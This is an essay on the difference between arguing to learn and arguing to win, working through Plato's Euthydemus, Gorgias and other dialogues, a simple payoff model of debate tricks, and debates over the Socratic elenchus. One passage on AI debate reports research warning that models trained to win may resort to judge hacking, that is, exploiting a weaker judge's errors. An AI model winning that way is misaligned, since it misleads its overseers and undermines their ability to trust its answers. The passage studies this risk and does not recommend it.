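# Truth-seeking and victory-seeking debate, from classical traditions to AI

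## What is the difference between arguing to find out and arguing to win?

In a debate, people give reasons for and against a claim. Some do it to learn whether the claim is true, others to defeat whoever disagrees. Fisher, Knobe and colleagues call these mindsets argue-to-learn and argue-to-win in *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*. They compare the first to a judge, who weighs arguments to discern the truth, and the second to a lawyer, who selects arguments to build one side's case. Long before psychology existed, thinkers in several parts of the world worried that debate for truth would turn into debate for victory, and they wrote rules to prevent it.

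The difference can be hard to hear. Suppose that a fever has spread through a village and Ana claims that the well caused it. Ben asks whether everyone who fell ill drank from the well, and Ana says yes. He asks whether anyone drank from it and stayed healthy, and Ana admits that the miller's family did. Ben says that the well can't be the whole cause, then, and adds that he has seen the family boil their water. Ana hadn't known that, and they now have a better claim than the one she began with: the water makes people ill unless they boil it.

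Suppose Ben instead wants to beat Ana in front of the village council. He asks the same questions and gets the same answers. "Then the well can't be the cause," he says, "because the miller's family drank the same water and they are fine." As before, he has seen them boil it, but this time he doesn't say so. Only that missing sentence and one changed word distinguish this conversation from the first. Every fact he has mentioned is true, Ana has no reply, and the council leaves the well open.

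### Who owes what to whom

Ana's claim about the well is the *thesis*, the claim in dispute. Ana is the *defender*, who maintains the thesis, and Ben is the *challenger*, who attacks it. Ben does this by asking questions, but a challenger can also raise objections or offer counter-arguments. The *judge* is whoever decides the outcome. Here the judge is a council, but it could also be a single person, an audience or an AI model. When Ana and Ben talk alone, they are the only judges.

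A *commitment* is a statement that a debater has granted and that the other side may bring up against them later. Once Ana grants that the miller's family drank the water, she can't argue as if they hadn't. The logician Charles Hamblin made this explicit in 1970 with a simple dialogue system that keeps a running record of each party's commitments. Walton (2011) explains in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* that speakers commit themselves to a statement by making it, by agreeing to it, or by accepting other statements from which it clearly follows. They don't have to believe it. So a challenger can beat a defender by showing that the defender's commitments conflict, whatever either of them believes.

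The *burden of proof* is the duty to support a claim, and a party who doesn't meet it loses the point. Walton's example is a quarrel about a garden rake. Alfred says that Bob stole it from Kathy, and Dana says that he didn't. When Dana asks for proof, Alfred replies that Bob took the rake from Kathy's yard and, when pressed again, that Mary saw it happen. Dana objects that Mary has lied in the past. Instead of defending Mary, Alfred asks Dana to prove that Bob did *not* steal the rake, which would shift the burden to Dana. This fails because Dana can point to a bill of sale showing that Bob had bought it. Without the bill, Dana might have looked beaten, even though Alfred hadn't answered the objection about Mary.

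Walton distinguishes two burdens of proof that are easy to confuse. Debaters set the global burden at the start, and it determines who wins. A local burden comes with each new assertion. A debater who can't meet the global burden has a reason to keep the discussion on the opponent's local ones.

### Aim, conduct and effect

Three things changed between the two versions of Ben's conversation. His aim changed from learning to winning. His conduct changed too, since he withheld a fact and let "the whole cause" become "the cause". The effect changed as well, because the council came away with a false belief. Writers on debate tend to treat aim, conduct and effect as one thing, but each can occur without the others.

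People can argue hard without wanting to win. Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, distinguish an adversarial attitude, which means arguing to win, from an adversarial stance, which means taking a role opposed to someone else's. A devil's advocate takes the stance without the attitude. Stevens and Cohen compare this to boxing, where a sparring partner's punch may feel just like an opponent's even though the sparring partner is an ally. Gentle conduct can also hide an adversarial attitude. For example, an arguer who insists on civility may leave the other side to choose between seeming mean and losing authority.

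Debaters can want victory and still play fair. *Eristic* is the old Greek name for argument aimed at victory or the appearance of it, regardless of the truth. *Dialectic And Eristic* (2014) describes its most typical feature as a readiness to win by any means that seem relevant to argument. The essay contrasts it with *antilogic*, which sets opposed arguments against each other on the same matter. A debater can practise antilogic relentlessly and still keep to the rules, so the essay places antilogic closer to sport and eristic closer to war. It also repeats the historian Theodor Gomperz's remark that "nobody ever called himself an Eristic". People apply the word to their rivals, which makes it difficult in practice to regulate debate by regulating motives.

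Experiments by Fisher and Knobe's team offer some evidence on how well outsiders can detect a debater's aim. They had pairs of strangers who disagreed about topics such as abortion and same-sex marriage chat online for four minutes on each of three issues. They told some pairs to outperform the other person and others to learn as much as they could. Independent raters gave the competitive chats higher scores for argumentativeness (4.22 against 3.41). In a later experiment, 213 people wrote essays for a competitive or a cooperative exchange that never took place, and raters found no difference in balance (3.07 against 3.10 on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant totally balanced). The aim therefore showed in the live chats but not in the essays, at least by this measure. Balance is a crude measure, though, because an essay can give all its space to one side and still be fair about the facts,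 and both groups leaned towards one side anyway.

In the same experiments, people in the cooperative chats were less inclined than those in the competitive chats to agree that, when two sides disagree, at least one must be wrong. People who had not argued at all gave about the same ratings as the competitors, which suggests that the cooperative mindset lowered belief in a single right answer. A debater who is eager to learn from the other side may be less willing to tell them they are mistaken.

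Sincere people can talk themselves into error, and Stevens and Cohen, drawing on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, explain why. People notice evidence for conclusions they already favour, and when they reason alone, they settle too quickly for weak arguments. They are much better at recognising a good objection from someone else than at thinking of it themselves. Groups whose members already agree just find more reasons for what they believe.

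But a contest between people who only want to win can inform a judge very well. A rival of Ben's in the room would gladly have told the council about the boiled water. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) analysed situations like this, in which parties with a stake in a decision give verifiable information to the person making it. They found that competition between the parties is not generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. When the decision maker is sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary, because such a judge can ask why Ben has stopped talking. Gentzkow and Kamenica, also economists, restate the most hopeful case, in which all the facts come out because, whatever they turn out to be, some party wants them known.

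That result depends heavily on the word "verifiable". The council could have confirmed every fact Ben mentioned and still drawn the wrong conclusion, because his argument relied on a shift in the meaning of "cause". Such moves are common in debates, and competition helps against them only if somebody can spot the shift and explain it to the judge.

### When a trick pays

A debate can have a purpose that none of its participants share. A table in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance* lists the main goal of a persuasion dialogue as resolving a conflict of views, and each participant's aim as persuading the others. This is fine as long as arguing well is the best way to persuade, but it becomes a problem when a trick works better.

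Some invented numbers, purely as an illustration, show when that happens. Suppose that a debater has the weaker side of a question, and that an honest argument for it wins 30% of the time. A trick is also available. It wins 60% of the time if nobody notices it, and never if somebody does. If *p* is the chance that somebody notices, the trick wins

0.6 × (1 − *p*)

of the time. This is more than 0.3 whenever *p* is below 0.5. So the trick pays whenever the judge or the opponent notices it less than half the time. At a detection rate of 40% it wins 36% of debates, and a debater who cares only about winning should use it.

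If honest argument wins 70% of the time for the debater with the stronger side, a trick that wins 60% at best is never worth using. The temptation to cheat falls mainly on whoever has the worse case, which is where cheating does the judge the most harm. But the temptation can spread. Suppose the stronger side cheats too, and honest argument for the weaker side now wins only 20% of the time. The same trick is then worth using as long as it is noticed less than two times in three.

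According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Aristotle's work on fallacies, an ambiguous word makes a bad argument look like a real deduction only as long as nobody notices the ambiguity. Noticing it is hard for inexperienced people, whom Aristotle compared to those who see things from a distance. The flaw is easy to see in one of his examples: five is two and three, two is even and three is odd, so five is both even and odd. Ben's argument about the well has a similar flaw, and a busy council could miss it.

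There are four remedies to watch for, and the same numbers show what each can do.

Changing the reward can discourage tricks. If a debater whose trick is detected loses the debate and also pays a fine as large as the prize for winning, the trick is worth using only if the detection rate is below about 19%. But a fine does nothing about tricks that nobody ever notices.

Debate rules can forbid a trick. For example, a rule might allow Ana to answer "in one sense yes, in another no" when Ben demands a plain yes. Clever debaters will look for a trick that the rule doesn't cover, but if the best one left wins only 40% of the time when unnoticed, it is worth using only if it is noticed less than 25% of the time. However, a rule strict enough to stop tricks may also stop honest moves that resemble them.

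The most direct remedy is to improve the judge. If a council notices 60% of tricks instead of 40%, a trick's success rate falls from 36% to 24%, below that of honest argument. But this remedy is often the least available, since people hold debates before a judge largely because the judge doesn't already know the answer.

One option is to choose or train debaters who care more about winning honestly. A debater who values a win by trickery half as much as an honest win gains nothing from tricks, however rarely they are detected. But someone has to distinguish these debaters from people who only sound like them, and Fisher's raters could not do that from written essays.

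### Where people worked on the problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Argument and Argumentation* surveys how Greek, Indian, Chinese, Latin and Islamicate philosophers thought about argument, and Tibetan and rabbinic debate belong beside these traditions. The Greek discussion flourished in the fifth and fourth centuries BCE, when Plato distinguished *dialectic*, which seeks truth, from eristic, which seeks victory. Chinese thinkers argued about disputation itself between roughly the fifth and third centuries BCE. The rabbinic disputes in the Mishnah and the Talmud come mostly from the first six centuries CE. In India, the Nyāya school, whose founding text dates from the early centuries CE, recognised one kind of debate for truth and two for victory, and its philosophers refined this scheme for more than a thousand years. Muslim theologians and jurists had a developed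 practice of disputation by the tenth century, and a general theory of it took shape around 1300. Disputation in the Latin schools and universities peaked from the twelfth to the fourteenth century. Tibetan monks began developing their own form of debate from Indian models in about the eleventh and twelfth centuries, and they still practise it.

In *AI debate*, AI models argue against each other and a weaker judge decides who is right. Designers of this protocol face the same problem because they tell or train the models to win. For example, the debaters' instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) make winning the primary objective and forbid conceding. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that training models to win debates can keep a judge reliable. But they think that unless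 designers restrict the debaters, the default result is probably *judge hacking*, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

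## How did Plato tell dialectic from eristic?

Ben won over the village council by letting "the whole cause" turn into "the cause". In the *Euthydemus* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924), Plato describes two brothers, Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, who teach moves of this kind for money. They used to teach fighting and courtroom speaking, and they now claim to teach virtue. Plato, who lived in Athens from about 427 to 347 BCE, wrote most of his philosophy as conversations in which his teacher Socrates usually asks the questions. Here Socrates asks the brothers to persuade a boy named Cleinias to care about wisdom and virtue, but they start refuting the boy instead.

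In a Greek debate by question and answer, the *answerer* is the defender and the *questioner* is the challenger. The judge here is a crowd that includes many of the brothers' admirers.

### A refutation for either answer

Euthydemus asks Cleinias who learns, the wise or the foolish. The boy blushes and looks to Socrates for help. Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that Cleinias will lose whichever answer he gives.

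Cleinias says that the wise learn. Euthydemus then gets him to agree to three things:

1. When Cleinias and the other boys were learning from their teachers, they did not yet know what they were learning.
2. Since they did not know it, they were not wise.
3. Since they were not wise, they were foolish.

Euthydemus concludes that the foolish learn, and the admirers cheer. Before Cleinias can recover, Dionysodorus asks which boys learnt the passages that the writing-master dictated. Cleinias says the wise ones did. Dionysodorus concludes that the wise learn after all, and that what Cleinias conceded to Euthydemus was wrong.

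Euthydemus's second question is whether people learn what they know or what they don't know. Cleinias says they learn what they don't know. Euthydemus replies that a dictation consists of letters, and Cleinias knows all his letters, so he must be learning what he knows. Dionysodorus then tells the boy that Euthydemus has deceived him. He argues that to learn is to receive knowledge, and people can only receive what they don't yet have, so they learn what they don't know, as Cleinias said at first.

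Socrates steps in before the brothers can start a third round, and explains to Cleinias that "learn" can mean either gaining knowledge or using knowledge one already has to take something in, which people more often call understanding. The conflict disappears once Cleinias separates the two meanings, because people who gain knowledge lack it beforehand, while people who follow a dictation already know their letters. The meaning of "wise" also shifts, although Socrates doesn't mention it. Euthydemus uses it to mean knowing the material, and his brother uses it to mean something more like being a capable pupil.

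The brothers can refute a right answer as easily as a wrong one, so their refutations are no evidence about who learns. Suppose a listener gives Cleinias's answer a 50% chance of being right, and a fair questioner refutes 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. If that questioner refutes the answer, the listener should lower the chance to 25%. If the questioner refutes every answer, the chance should stay at 50%. Socrates makes much the same point when he tells Cleinias that a person could master all such tricks and know no more about the subject than before. He compares the brothers to people who pull away a stool when somebody is about to sit down.

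### No qualifications allowed

Later in Plato's *Euthydemus*, Euthydemus sets out to prove that Socrates knows everything and has always known it. He asks whether Socrates knows things by means of something. Socrates asks whether he means the soul, and Euthydemus tells him he should be ashamed to ask a question when it is his turn to answer. Socrates then says he knows by means of his soul, which is more than Euthydemus asked for. He says he always knows by this means "whenever" he knows, and that he knows everything by this means, or at least everything "that I know". Euthydemus objects to both qualifications. Socrates gives way, and Euthydemus announces that Socrates has now admitted to knowing everything, always, even before he was born.

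The qualifications that Euthydemus wants removed are what keep Socrates's answers true. Let K(*x*, *t*) mean that Socrates knows *x* at time *t*, and S(*x*, *t*) that he knows *x* at time *t* by means of his soul. Socrates wants to say

for every *x* and *t*: if K(*x*, *t*), then S(*x*, *t*).

This could be true of somebody who knows almost nothing. Without the "if" clause it becomes

for every *x* and *t*: S(*x*, *t*),

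which makes him omniscient.

A rule against counter-questions and added conditions does have an honest use, because a defender who can keep qualifying an answer never has to commit to anything. Aristotle later worked out when an answerer may draw a distinction. But Euthydemus isn't trying to pin down what Socrates thinks. When Socrates asks whether he would be content with an answer to a meaning Euthydemus didn't intend, he says yes, though such an answer would be useless to somebody who wanted to learn Socrates's view.

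Socrates escapes by taking seriously the conclusion that he knows everything. He asks where he learned that good men are unjust. Dionysodorus truthfully answers, "Nowhere," and Euthydemus scolds his brother for spoiling the argument.

### Plato's tests for dialectic

Plato never gives a single list of his criteria for telling dialectic from eristic. El Murr (2020), in *Eristic, Antilogy and the Equal Disposition of Men and Women*, lists about fifteen places in six dialogues where "eristic" or a related word occurs. In five passages, two of which don't use any of these words, Plato gives criteria that a listener could try to apply.

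In Plato's *Meno* (translated 1924), Socrates defines shape as the only thing that always accompanies colour. Meno asks what he would say to somebody who claimed not to know what colour was. Socrates replies that he would tell an eristic questioner that he had given his answer and it was the questioner's job to refute it. Among friends he would use points that the other person acknowledges knowing, so he starts again from the idea of a limit, which Meno says he understands. The brothers could pass this test too, since Cleinias acknowledged every point they used to trick him. They fail it only if acknowledging a point includes understanding the sense in which the questioner will use it.

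In the *Republic*, Socrates gives a better test, which is whether a speaker divides the subject into kinds, as a dialectician does, or argues from a word alone. He has proposed that women should do the same work as men in guarding and ruling the city. He imagines an opponent objecting that men and women differ in nature, and that Socrates has already agreed that different natures should have different work. Socrates answers that the opponent is arguing from a word and hasn't asked which differences matter for which work. Bald men differ from long-haired men too, but nobody would forbid one group to make shoes because the other does.

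This test exposes the trick with "learn", and anybody with a transcript can apply it. But a defender in trouble can always draw another distinction, even an irrelevant one, so somebody still has to decide which distinctions matter. Socrates also remarks that many people fall into eristic against their will and believe they are arguing properly. If he is right, eristic can't consist only in wanting to win.

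Plato's *Philebus* (translated 1925) adds that disputatious people jump from one to infinity and ignore everything in between. Socrates uses the alphabet as an example. Vocal sound is a single thing and also endlessly various, but a person who can read knows the kinds in between, such as vowels and consonants. The brothers make a similar jump when they go from "not wise" to "foolish", leaving no room for a boy who knows his letters but hasn't yet learnt the poem. But everyone leaves out steps, and Socrates also criticises people who go too slowly. A missing step is a sign of eristic only if putting it back would change the conclusion.

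In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates imagines the sophist Protagoras complaining about Socrates's own behaviour. (Sophists were travelling teachers who charged for lessons, above all in public speaking.) *Dialectic And Eristic* quotes the passage, which says that a disputer may trip up his opponent as often as he likes and make fun of him. A dialectician is in earnest, corrects the other person only when necessary, and points out the errors that are that person's own fault or come from the company he has kept. The difference shows in what each does after a refutation. Once Cleinias has been refuted, the brothers prepare to refute him again. Socrates explains to the boy what happened, then asks him what people need in order to live well, and Cleinias eventually agrees that he ought to pursue wisdom.

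The most personal test, in the *Gorgias*, is whether a person is glad to be refuted. Socrates says that he is even gladder to be refuted than to refute others, since it is better to lose a false belief oneself than to rid somebody else of one. He asks Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, whether he is the same kind of person, and Gorgias says yes, as anybody would. Socrates himself is obviously teasing when he tells Euthydemus that he will be "only too glad" to lose the argument about knowing everything. Behaviour under pressure is better evidence than such claims. Euthydemus, for instance, treats a true answer from his own brother as a mistake because it loses them the point.

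### Misology and the puppies

In the *Phaedo*, set on the day of his death, Socrates warns his friends against *misology*, the hatred of argument, which he compares to the hatred of people. Somebody who repeatedly trusts people completely and finds them false eventually decides that nobody is any good. In the same way, somebody with no skill in judging arguments who repeatedly accepts them and later finds them false eventually concludes that no argument is sound. Socrates thinks that people who spend their time on antilogic are especially likely to come to hate argument. He advises people disappointed by arguments to blame their own lack of skill and keep inquiring.

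Ülgen writes in *Countering the Formidable Accuser* (2025) that Athenians had already seen misology on stage. In Aristophanes's comedy the *Clouds*, first performed in 423 BCE, a man in debt wants his son to learn how a weaker argument can defeat a stronger one. The son learns this at Socrates's school, defeats the creditors, then beats his father and argues persuasively that he was right to do so. The father then leads an attack on the school. Ülgen reads the *Euthydemus* as Plato's attempt to show that the sophists, not Socrates, caused the distrust of argument.

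Plato also worried about how argument affects the young. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that youngsters who get their first taste of argument use it for fun. They imitate the people who refuted them by contradicting everybody, and enjoy tearing at all comers like puppies. When a young man is asked what is honourable, he gives the answer he learnt as a child, and somebody refutes it. After this has happened many times, he believes that nothing is more honourable than shameful, and has found nothing to replace his old beliefs. Socrates compares him to an adopted son who discovers that his parents aren't his own, can't find the real ones, and so starts listening to flatterers.

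Socrates's solution is to let nobody in his ideal city study dialectic before the age of thirty. The rulers choose candidates who have done well in earlier studies, in war and in their other duties, and who have orderly, stable characters. Those chosen spend five years on dialectic and then fifteen in public office, and the best go on to the highest studies at fifty.

Isocrates, who ran a rival school, also wrote that young men enjoyed eristic dialogues more than they should and that older men found them insufferable. But an age limit works poorly by itself, since the eristics Euthydemus and Dionysodorus are both old. It would also have kept Cleinias away from Socrates, whose questions did him good. And in Plato's *Apology*, Socrates says at his trial that the young men who went around refuting their elders were imitating him.

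### Does Socrates pass?

An obvious objection is that Plato wrote both parts and had reasons to make the brothers ridiculous and Socrates kind. "Eristic" comes from *eris*, the Greek for strife. *Dialectic And Eristic* reports that the historian Edward Schiappa searched surviving Greek texts and found that the word first appears in Plato. Others soon used it too. People gave it as a nickname to the Megarians, the followers of Euclid of Megara, a companion of Socrates, and later called the same school the Dialecticians. Chance (1992), in *Plato's Euthydemus*, notes that Isocrates repeatedly tried to pin the label "eristic" on Plato.

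Plato seems to have known how loosely people used such words. Long (2023), in *The Sophists' Detractors and Plato's Representation of Socrates*, collects scenes in which Socrates corrects critics of the sophists. One critic, Anytus, says that sophists ruin the young, then admits he has never met one. Anytus later helped prosecute Socrates on a similar charge. Long argues that in such scenes Plato defends Socrates by placing him beside the sophists, without trying to separate them.

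Socrates's own arguments don't always look better than his rivals'. Minutes after rescuing Cleinias, he gets the boy to agree that wisdom is the same as good fortune, because skilled flute-players, pilots and generals have the best luck. Cleinias is surprised, with reason, since a skilled pilot can still meet a hurricane. Readers would call this argument a trick if Dionysodorus had made it. Socrates's method could also disorient the people he questioned. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno says that Socrates has bewitched him and numbed his tongue like an electric ray.

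The most awkward passage is in the *Sophist*, where a visitor from the Greek city of Elea tries to define a sophist. He classes as eristic all skilled argument by question and answer about justice and other general matters, which would include most of what Socrates did. Later he describes people who question someone who overestimates his own knowledge and show him that his answers conflict. The person becomes angry with himself and gentler towards others, and he is ready to learn, as a patient is ready for food once a doctor has purged him. This describes the *elenchus* well, Socrates's way of drawing a contradiction out of a person's own answers. The visitor hesitates to call its practitioners sophists, saying that a wolf also resembles a dog, and settles on the name "noble sophistry".

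According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)*, G. B. Kerferd argued in 1981 that the sophists practised both eristic, which Socrates despised, and a different method, antilogic. In antilogic, a challenger argues from the opponent's position to its opposite, so that the opponent has to give up the position or accept both. Kerferd thought that Socrates regarded antilogic as a necessary but incomplete step towards dialectic, and that Plato considered it neither good nor bad in itself. That would explain why Socrates's refutations look so much like a sophist's. But El Murr points out that antilogic and eristic tend to coincide in practice in the *Republic*'s discussion of men and women, even though Plato keeps the concepts apart.

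Alexander Nehamas replied in 1990 that the elenchus differs from eristic because Socrates cares about the truth. The elenchus is much harder to tell from antilogic, because the result of both depends on how well the other person can defend himself that day. In Plato's later works, dialectic has a distinctive object, the Forms, which are perfect and unchanging standards such as justice itself. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that few philosophers would accept the Forms just to get a definition of honest debate.

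Swanson, in *Socratic Dialectic between Philosophy and Politics in Euthydemus 305e5-306d1*, also distinguishes dialectic from eristic by its aim. On this reading, one art shares in another only if both aim at the same end. Socratic dialectic shares in philosophy and makes Socrates partly wise. Eristic aims at pleasure, so it only imitates philosophy, however close the resemblance.

Socrates and the brothers differ in how they argue, as well as in purpose. He explains the double meaning of "learn", whereas they need Cleinias not to notice it. He also lets an answerer qualify an answer, which they forbid. These differences would remain even if he secretly wanted to win. But a subtler opponent could copy Socrates' behavior, so it only distinguishes him from clumsy ones. Sincerity doesn't guarantee good arguments either, as Socrates' argument about luck shows.

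Even the debater may be unsure whether he is arguing for truth or for victory. In the *Phaedo*, just after the warning about misology, Socrates admits that with his death so close, he may be arguing for the soul's immortality like someone who wants to win. He asks his friends to care little about him and much more about the truth, and to oppose him with every argument they have.

That request suggests what to do if two debaters differ only in purpose. A listener who can't tell what a debater's purpose is can still check the arguments, since a vain person's refutation can be sound. But the listener may miss what a debater leaves out, as Ben left out the boiled water. To guard against such omissions, a listener needs a well-informed opponent or some reason to trust the debater.

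The long selection in the *Republic* is one way to get such a reason. Before trusting candidates with argument, the rulers watch them for decades in situations where pretending to love the truth would take effort and sacrifice. This might work in a city with Plato's schools and rulers willing to wait that long. It also requires rulers who can already recognise a lover of truth, and Plato's city chooses those rulers through the same selection.

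## Can refutation show what is true, or only inconsistency?

Even if Socrates loves the truth and argues without tricks, it isn't obvious that he can find the truth by refuting people. In an elenchus he argues only from what the other person has said, and that person can contradict himself even when the claim under attack is correct.

An elenchus has roughly this form, according to Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*:

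1. Socrates asks a question, and the defender answers with a thesis, *p*.
2. Socrates asks more questions, and the defender grants further statements, *q*, *r* and *s*.
3. Socrates shows that *q*, *r* and *s* together entail not-*p*.
4. So *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* can't all be true.

Wolfsdorf's survey *Socratic Philosophizing* gives an example from Plato's *Charmides*. Charmides defines sound-mindedness as restraint, then grants that sound-mindedness is always fine and that restraint sometimes isn't. He and Socrates drop the definition, but Charmides could have kept it and decided instead that restraint is always fine. The three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, and the refutation rules out only the one in which all three are true. The definition is true in three of the other seven.

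### The argument with Polus

In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated 1925), Socrates argues with Polus, a pupil of Gorgias who thinks a criminal can be happy. Polus tells the story of Archelaus, who murdered his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother on the way to ruling Macedonia. Polus is sure that Archelaus is happy. When Socrates disagrees, Polus tells him to ask anyone in the room. Socrates replies that law courts count witnesses, but a crowd of witnesses can be wrong, so he wants only Polus himself as a witness.

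Polus's thesis is that suffering wrong is worse than doing it. He then makes four admissions:

1. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
2. Things are fine because they are pleasant or beneficial, and shameful because they are painful or bad.
3. So if one thing is more shameful than another, it must be more painful, or worse, or both.
4. Doing wrong isn't more painful than suffering it.

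Socrates concludes that doing wrong must be worse than suffering it. Polus agrees that nobody would then choose to do wrong rather than suffer it, but Plato has him add "by this argument at least".

Critics object that Socrates changes whose feelings he is talking about. To get the second admission, he points out that beautiful bodies delight the people who look at them. For the fourth, he asks whether wrongdoers feel more pain than their victims. The classicist Gregory Vlastos attacked this move in 1967. The Dissoi Blogoi blog post *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005) explains his objection that "painful" is a relative term, so Socrates has to specify who feels the pain. If an act is shameful because it pains onlookers, he should have asked whether they find it more painful to think about the wrongdoer or about the victim. Polus might have said the wrongdoer, and then nothing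 would follow about whether doing wrong is worse than suffering it. The argument would be valid if Socrates meant throughout the pain of the people involved, but then Polus would have much less reason to grant the second admission.

"Worse" has a similar problem. An earlier post on Dissoi Blogoi points out that people may condemn an act because it harms them or their community, whether or not it harms the person who does it.

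Vlastos concluded that Socrates had defeated Polus without refuting his view. Roberts reports in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias* that many of the argument's defenders think it is valid once the ambiguities are cleared up. Michelle Carpenter and Ronald Polansky think that Socrates cheats on purpose. In their view, he wrongs Polus by arguing unfairly, which illustrates what he and Polus are discussing.

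Even if the argument is valid, Polus could save his thesis by taking back an admission. Callicles, who speaks next, rejects the first one, that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. He says this is true only by convention, not by nature, and complains that Polus was ashamed to say what he thought. Roberts thinks Callicles reads too much into what Polus said. But rejecting the admission gives Callicles a consistent way to hold the thesis that Socrates has just refuted.

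### Why does Socrates call the thesis false?

Socrates treats the matter as settled. Later in the conversation Plato has him ask Polus, "has it not been proved that this was a true statement?" In 1983 Vlastos asked what entitles him to say this, when all he has shown is that Polus's statements conflict. Vlastos's answer was that Socrates relies on two assumptions:

- **A.** Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
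- **B.** Socrates's own moral beliefs are consistent.

If Socrates had a false moral belief, then by A he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, and B rules that out. So all his moral beliefs are true. Socrates shares the beliefs that Polus admits to, so those are true, and Polus's thesis is false. If Polus takes back an admission, then by A he still has other beliefs from which Socrates can start again.

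Parts of the *Gorgias* fit the view that refutation can show what is true. Socrates tells Polus that everyone, Polus included, already believes that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. He also says that the truth is never refuted, which implies that whatever he refutes is false. He must mean refuted by fair argument, since Euthydemus and his brother could refute any statement, true or false. Near the end, he tells Callicles that reasons of "steel and adamant" hold his own conclusion in place.

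But in the same speech Socrates says that he doesn't know how the matter stands, only that nobody he has met could deny his conclusion without becoming ridiculous. This track record gives A less support than Vlastos needed. It suggests that people who denied the conclusion also had beliefs that conflicted with their denial, but it doesn't show that those beliefs were true. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith made this objection in 1984.

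They also found a gap in the logic, which Wolfsdorf explains. According to A, a false moral belief conflicts with some true beliefs, but these needn't all be moral. Suppose a man thinks it is fine to give small children wine and wrong to give them anything harmful. His moral beliefs are consistent with each other, and conflict only when he adds the medical belief that wine harms small children. In the same way, Socrates could have consistent moral beliefs, one of which is false.

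Richard Kraut thought Socrates didn't need A. Every proof starts from something unproved, and Socrates simply chooses premises he finds compelling. Vlastos conceded that only the *Gorgias* contains evidence for A. John Cooper takes a view close to Kraut's in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998). He thinks Socrates had no elaborate theory, and that everyone present found the admissions so plausible that they were content to reject the thesis until somebody found an answer.

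It is reasonable to reject a thesis when the admissions that contradict it are more plausible. That is hard to believe in Polus's case. His second admission is a general theory of what makes bodies, music, laws and studies fine, and he accepts it after a few examples. He has surely thought longer about whether he would rather be Archelaus or one of Archelaus's victims than about that theory.

### Beliefs of equal standing

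Benson denies that Socrates gives the admissions any higher standing than the thesis. Socrates requires only that the defender believe both, so a conflict between them can't count against the thesis in particular. In the *Laches*, for instance, Socrates wants to use the premise that an unskilled man who dives into a well is braver than a skilled diver. Whether he may do so depends only on whether Laches, a general, believes it. Benson looked for some other property that all the admissions share, such as being obvious or being believed by Socrates, and found none.

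Suppose, for example, that a thesis has a 50% chance of being true, and that it and two admissions seem unrelated until someone notices that the three cannot all be true. If each admission had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that the thesis is true falls to about 16%. If each had only a 50% chance, the thesis falls to about 43%, and so does each admission.

For Benson, an elenchus does show that the defender lacks knowledge, which is also what Plato's "noble sophistry" exposes. Someone whose beliefs about courage are inconsistent doesn't know what courage is. Benson counts 34 people who talk with Socrates in 14 dialogues, 21 of whom have some claim to wisdom that Socrates examines. None of the 21 proves wise, and Socrates persuades only seven of them that they are ignorant. Plato's readers can see that the other 14 are ignorant too.

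It is also hard to explain everything Socrates does as an attempt to expose ignorance. Gentzler, in *Recollection and "The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus"*, points out that in the *Euthyphro* and the *Hippias Major*, Socrates continues the inquiry once the other person is stuck, and offers his own proposals for them to test. In the *Charmides*, Socrates says that it doesn't matter who made a statement, only whether it is true. Benson can reply that Socrates has other methods besides the elenchus. But Socrates tests his own proposals by much the same kind of questioning, so these other methods are hard to separate from the elenchus.

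### Can many refutations do what one can't?

Brickhouse and Smith took a middle position in 1991. They agreed that a single elenchus exposes only inconsistency, but they thought Socrates could gain real support for a belief by testing it repeatedly, on himself and on others.

Repetition could help if Socrates refutes the same thesis many times using different admissions from different people. Anyone who keeps the thesis must then reject at least one admission from every conversation, while anyone who gives it up can keep them all. In the example where each admission has a 50% probability, five refutations that each use two new admissions lower the probability of the thesis to about 19%, and ten lower it to about 5%. Ten refutations from the same two admissions would leave it at 43%.

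So the support depends on how different the conversations are. Socrates mostly questioned Greeks of his own time, who could share a mistake. If Callicles is right that shame makes people say doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, then every refutation that starts from this admission has the same weakness. Brickhouse and Smith also think that people caught in a contradiction tend to give up whichever belief they hold less deeply. This improves them only if their deepest moral beliefs are right. Socrates thinks these beliefs are right, because in his experience people who disagree with him end up yielding. But they might yield because he is better at arguing.

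In 2009 Santana proposed another source of support for the admissions, which is that Socrates and the defender both accept them, while only the defender accepts the thesis. If two people both think that the man in the distance is Jones, each has more reason to believe it. But their agreement is stronger evidence when they look separately, and in an elenchus Socrates usually suggests the admission and the defender agrees to it.

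The philosopher Donald Davidson was more hopeful. In *Plato's Philosopher*, he agrees that the elenchus alone leads at best to consistency, and he warns that people who make their beliefs consistent may lose true beliefs as easily as false ones. If Socrates is right, Callicles is an example, since he removes Polus's contradiction by giving up the true belief. But Davidson thinks Plato tried several grander methods, gave up on each, and finally returned to the idea of reaching truth through consistency.

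Davidson's own philosophy of language gives a reason to think this could work. He argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, because an interpreter who took most of them to be false couldn't tell what they were about. If he was right, false beliefs should tend to conflict with true ones, so people who keep removing contradictions have some hope of removing the false beliefs. But someone could have mostly true beliefs, about things like wells, ships and flutes, and still be wrong about justice.

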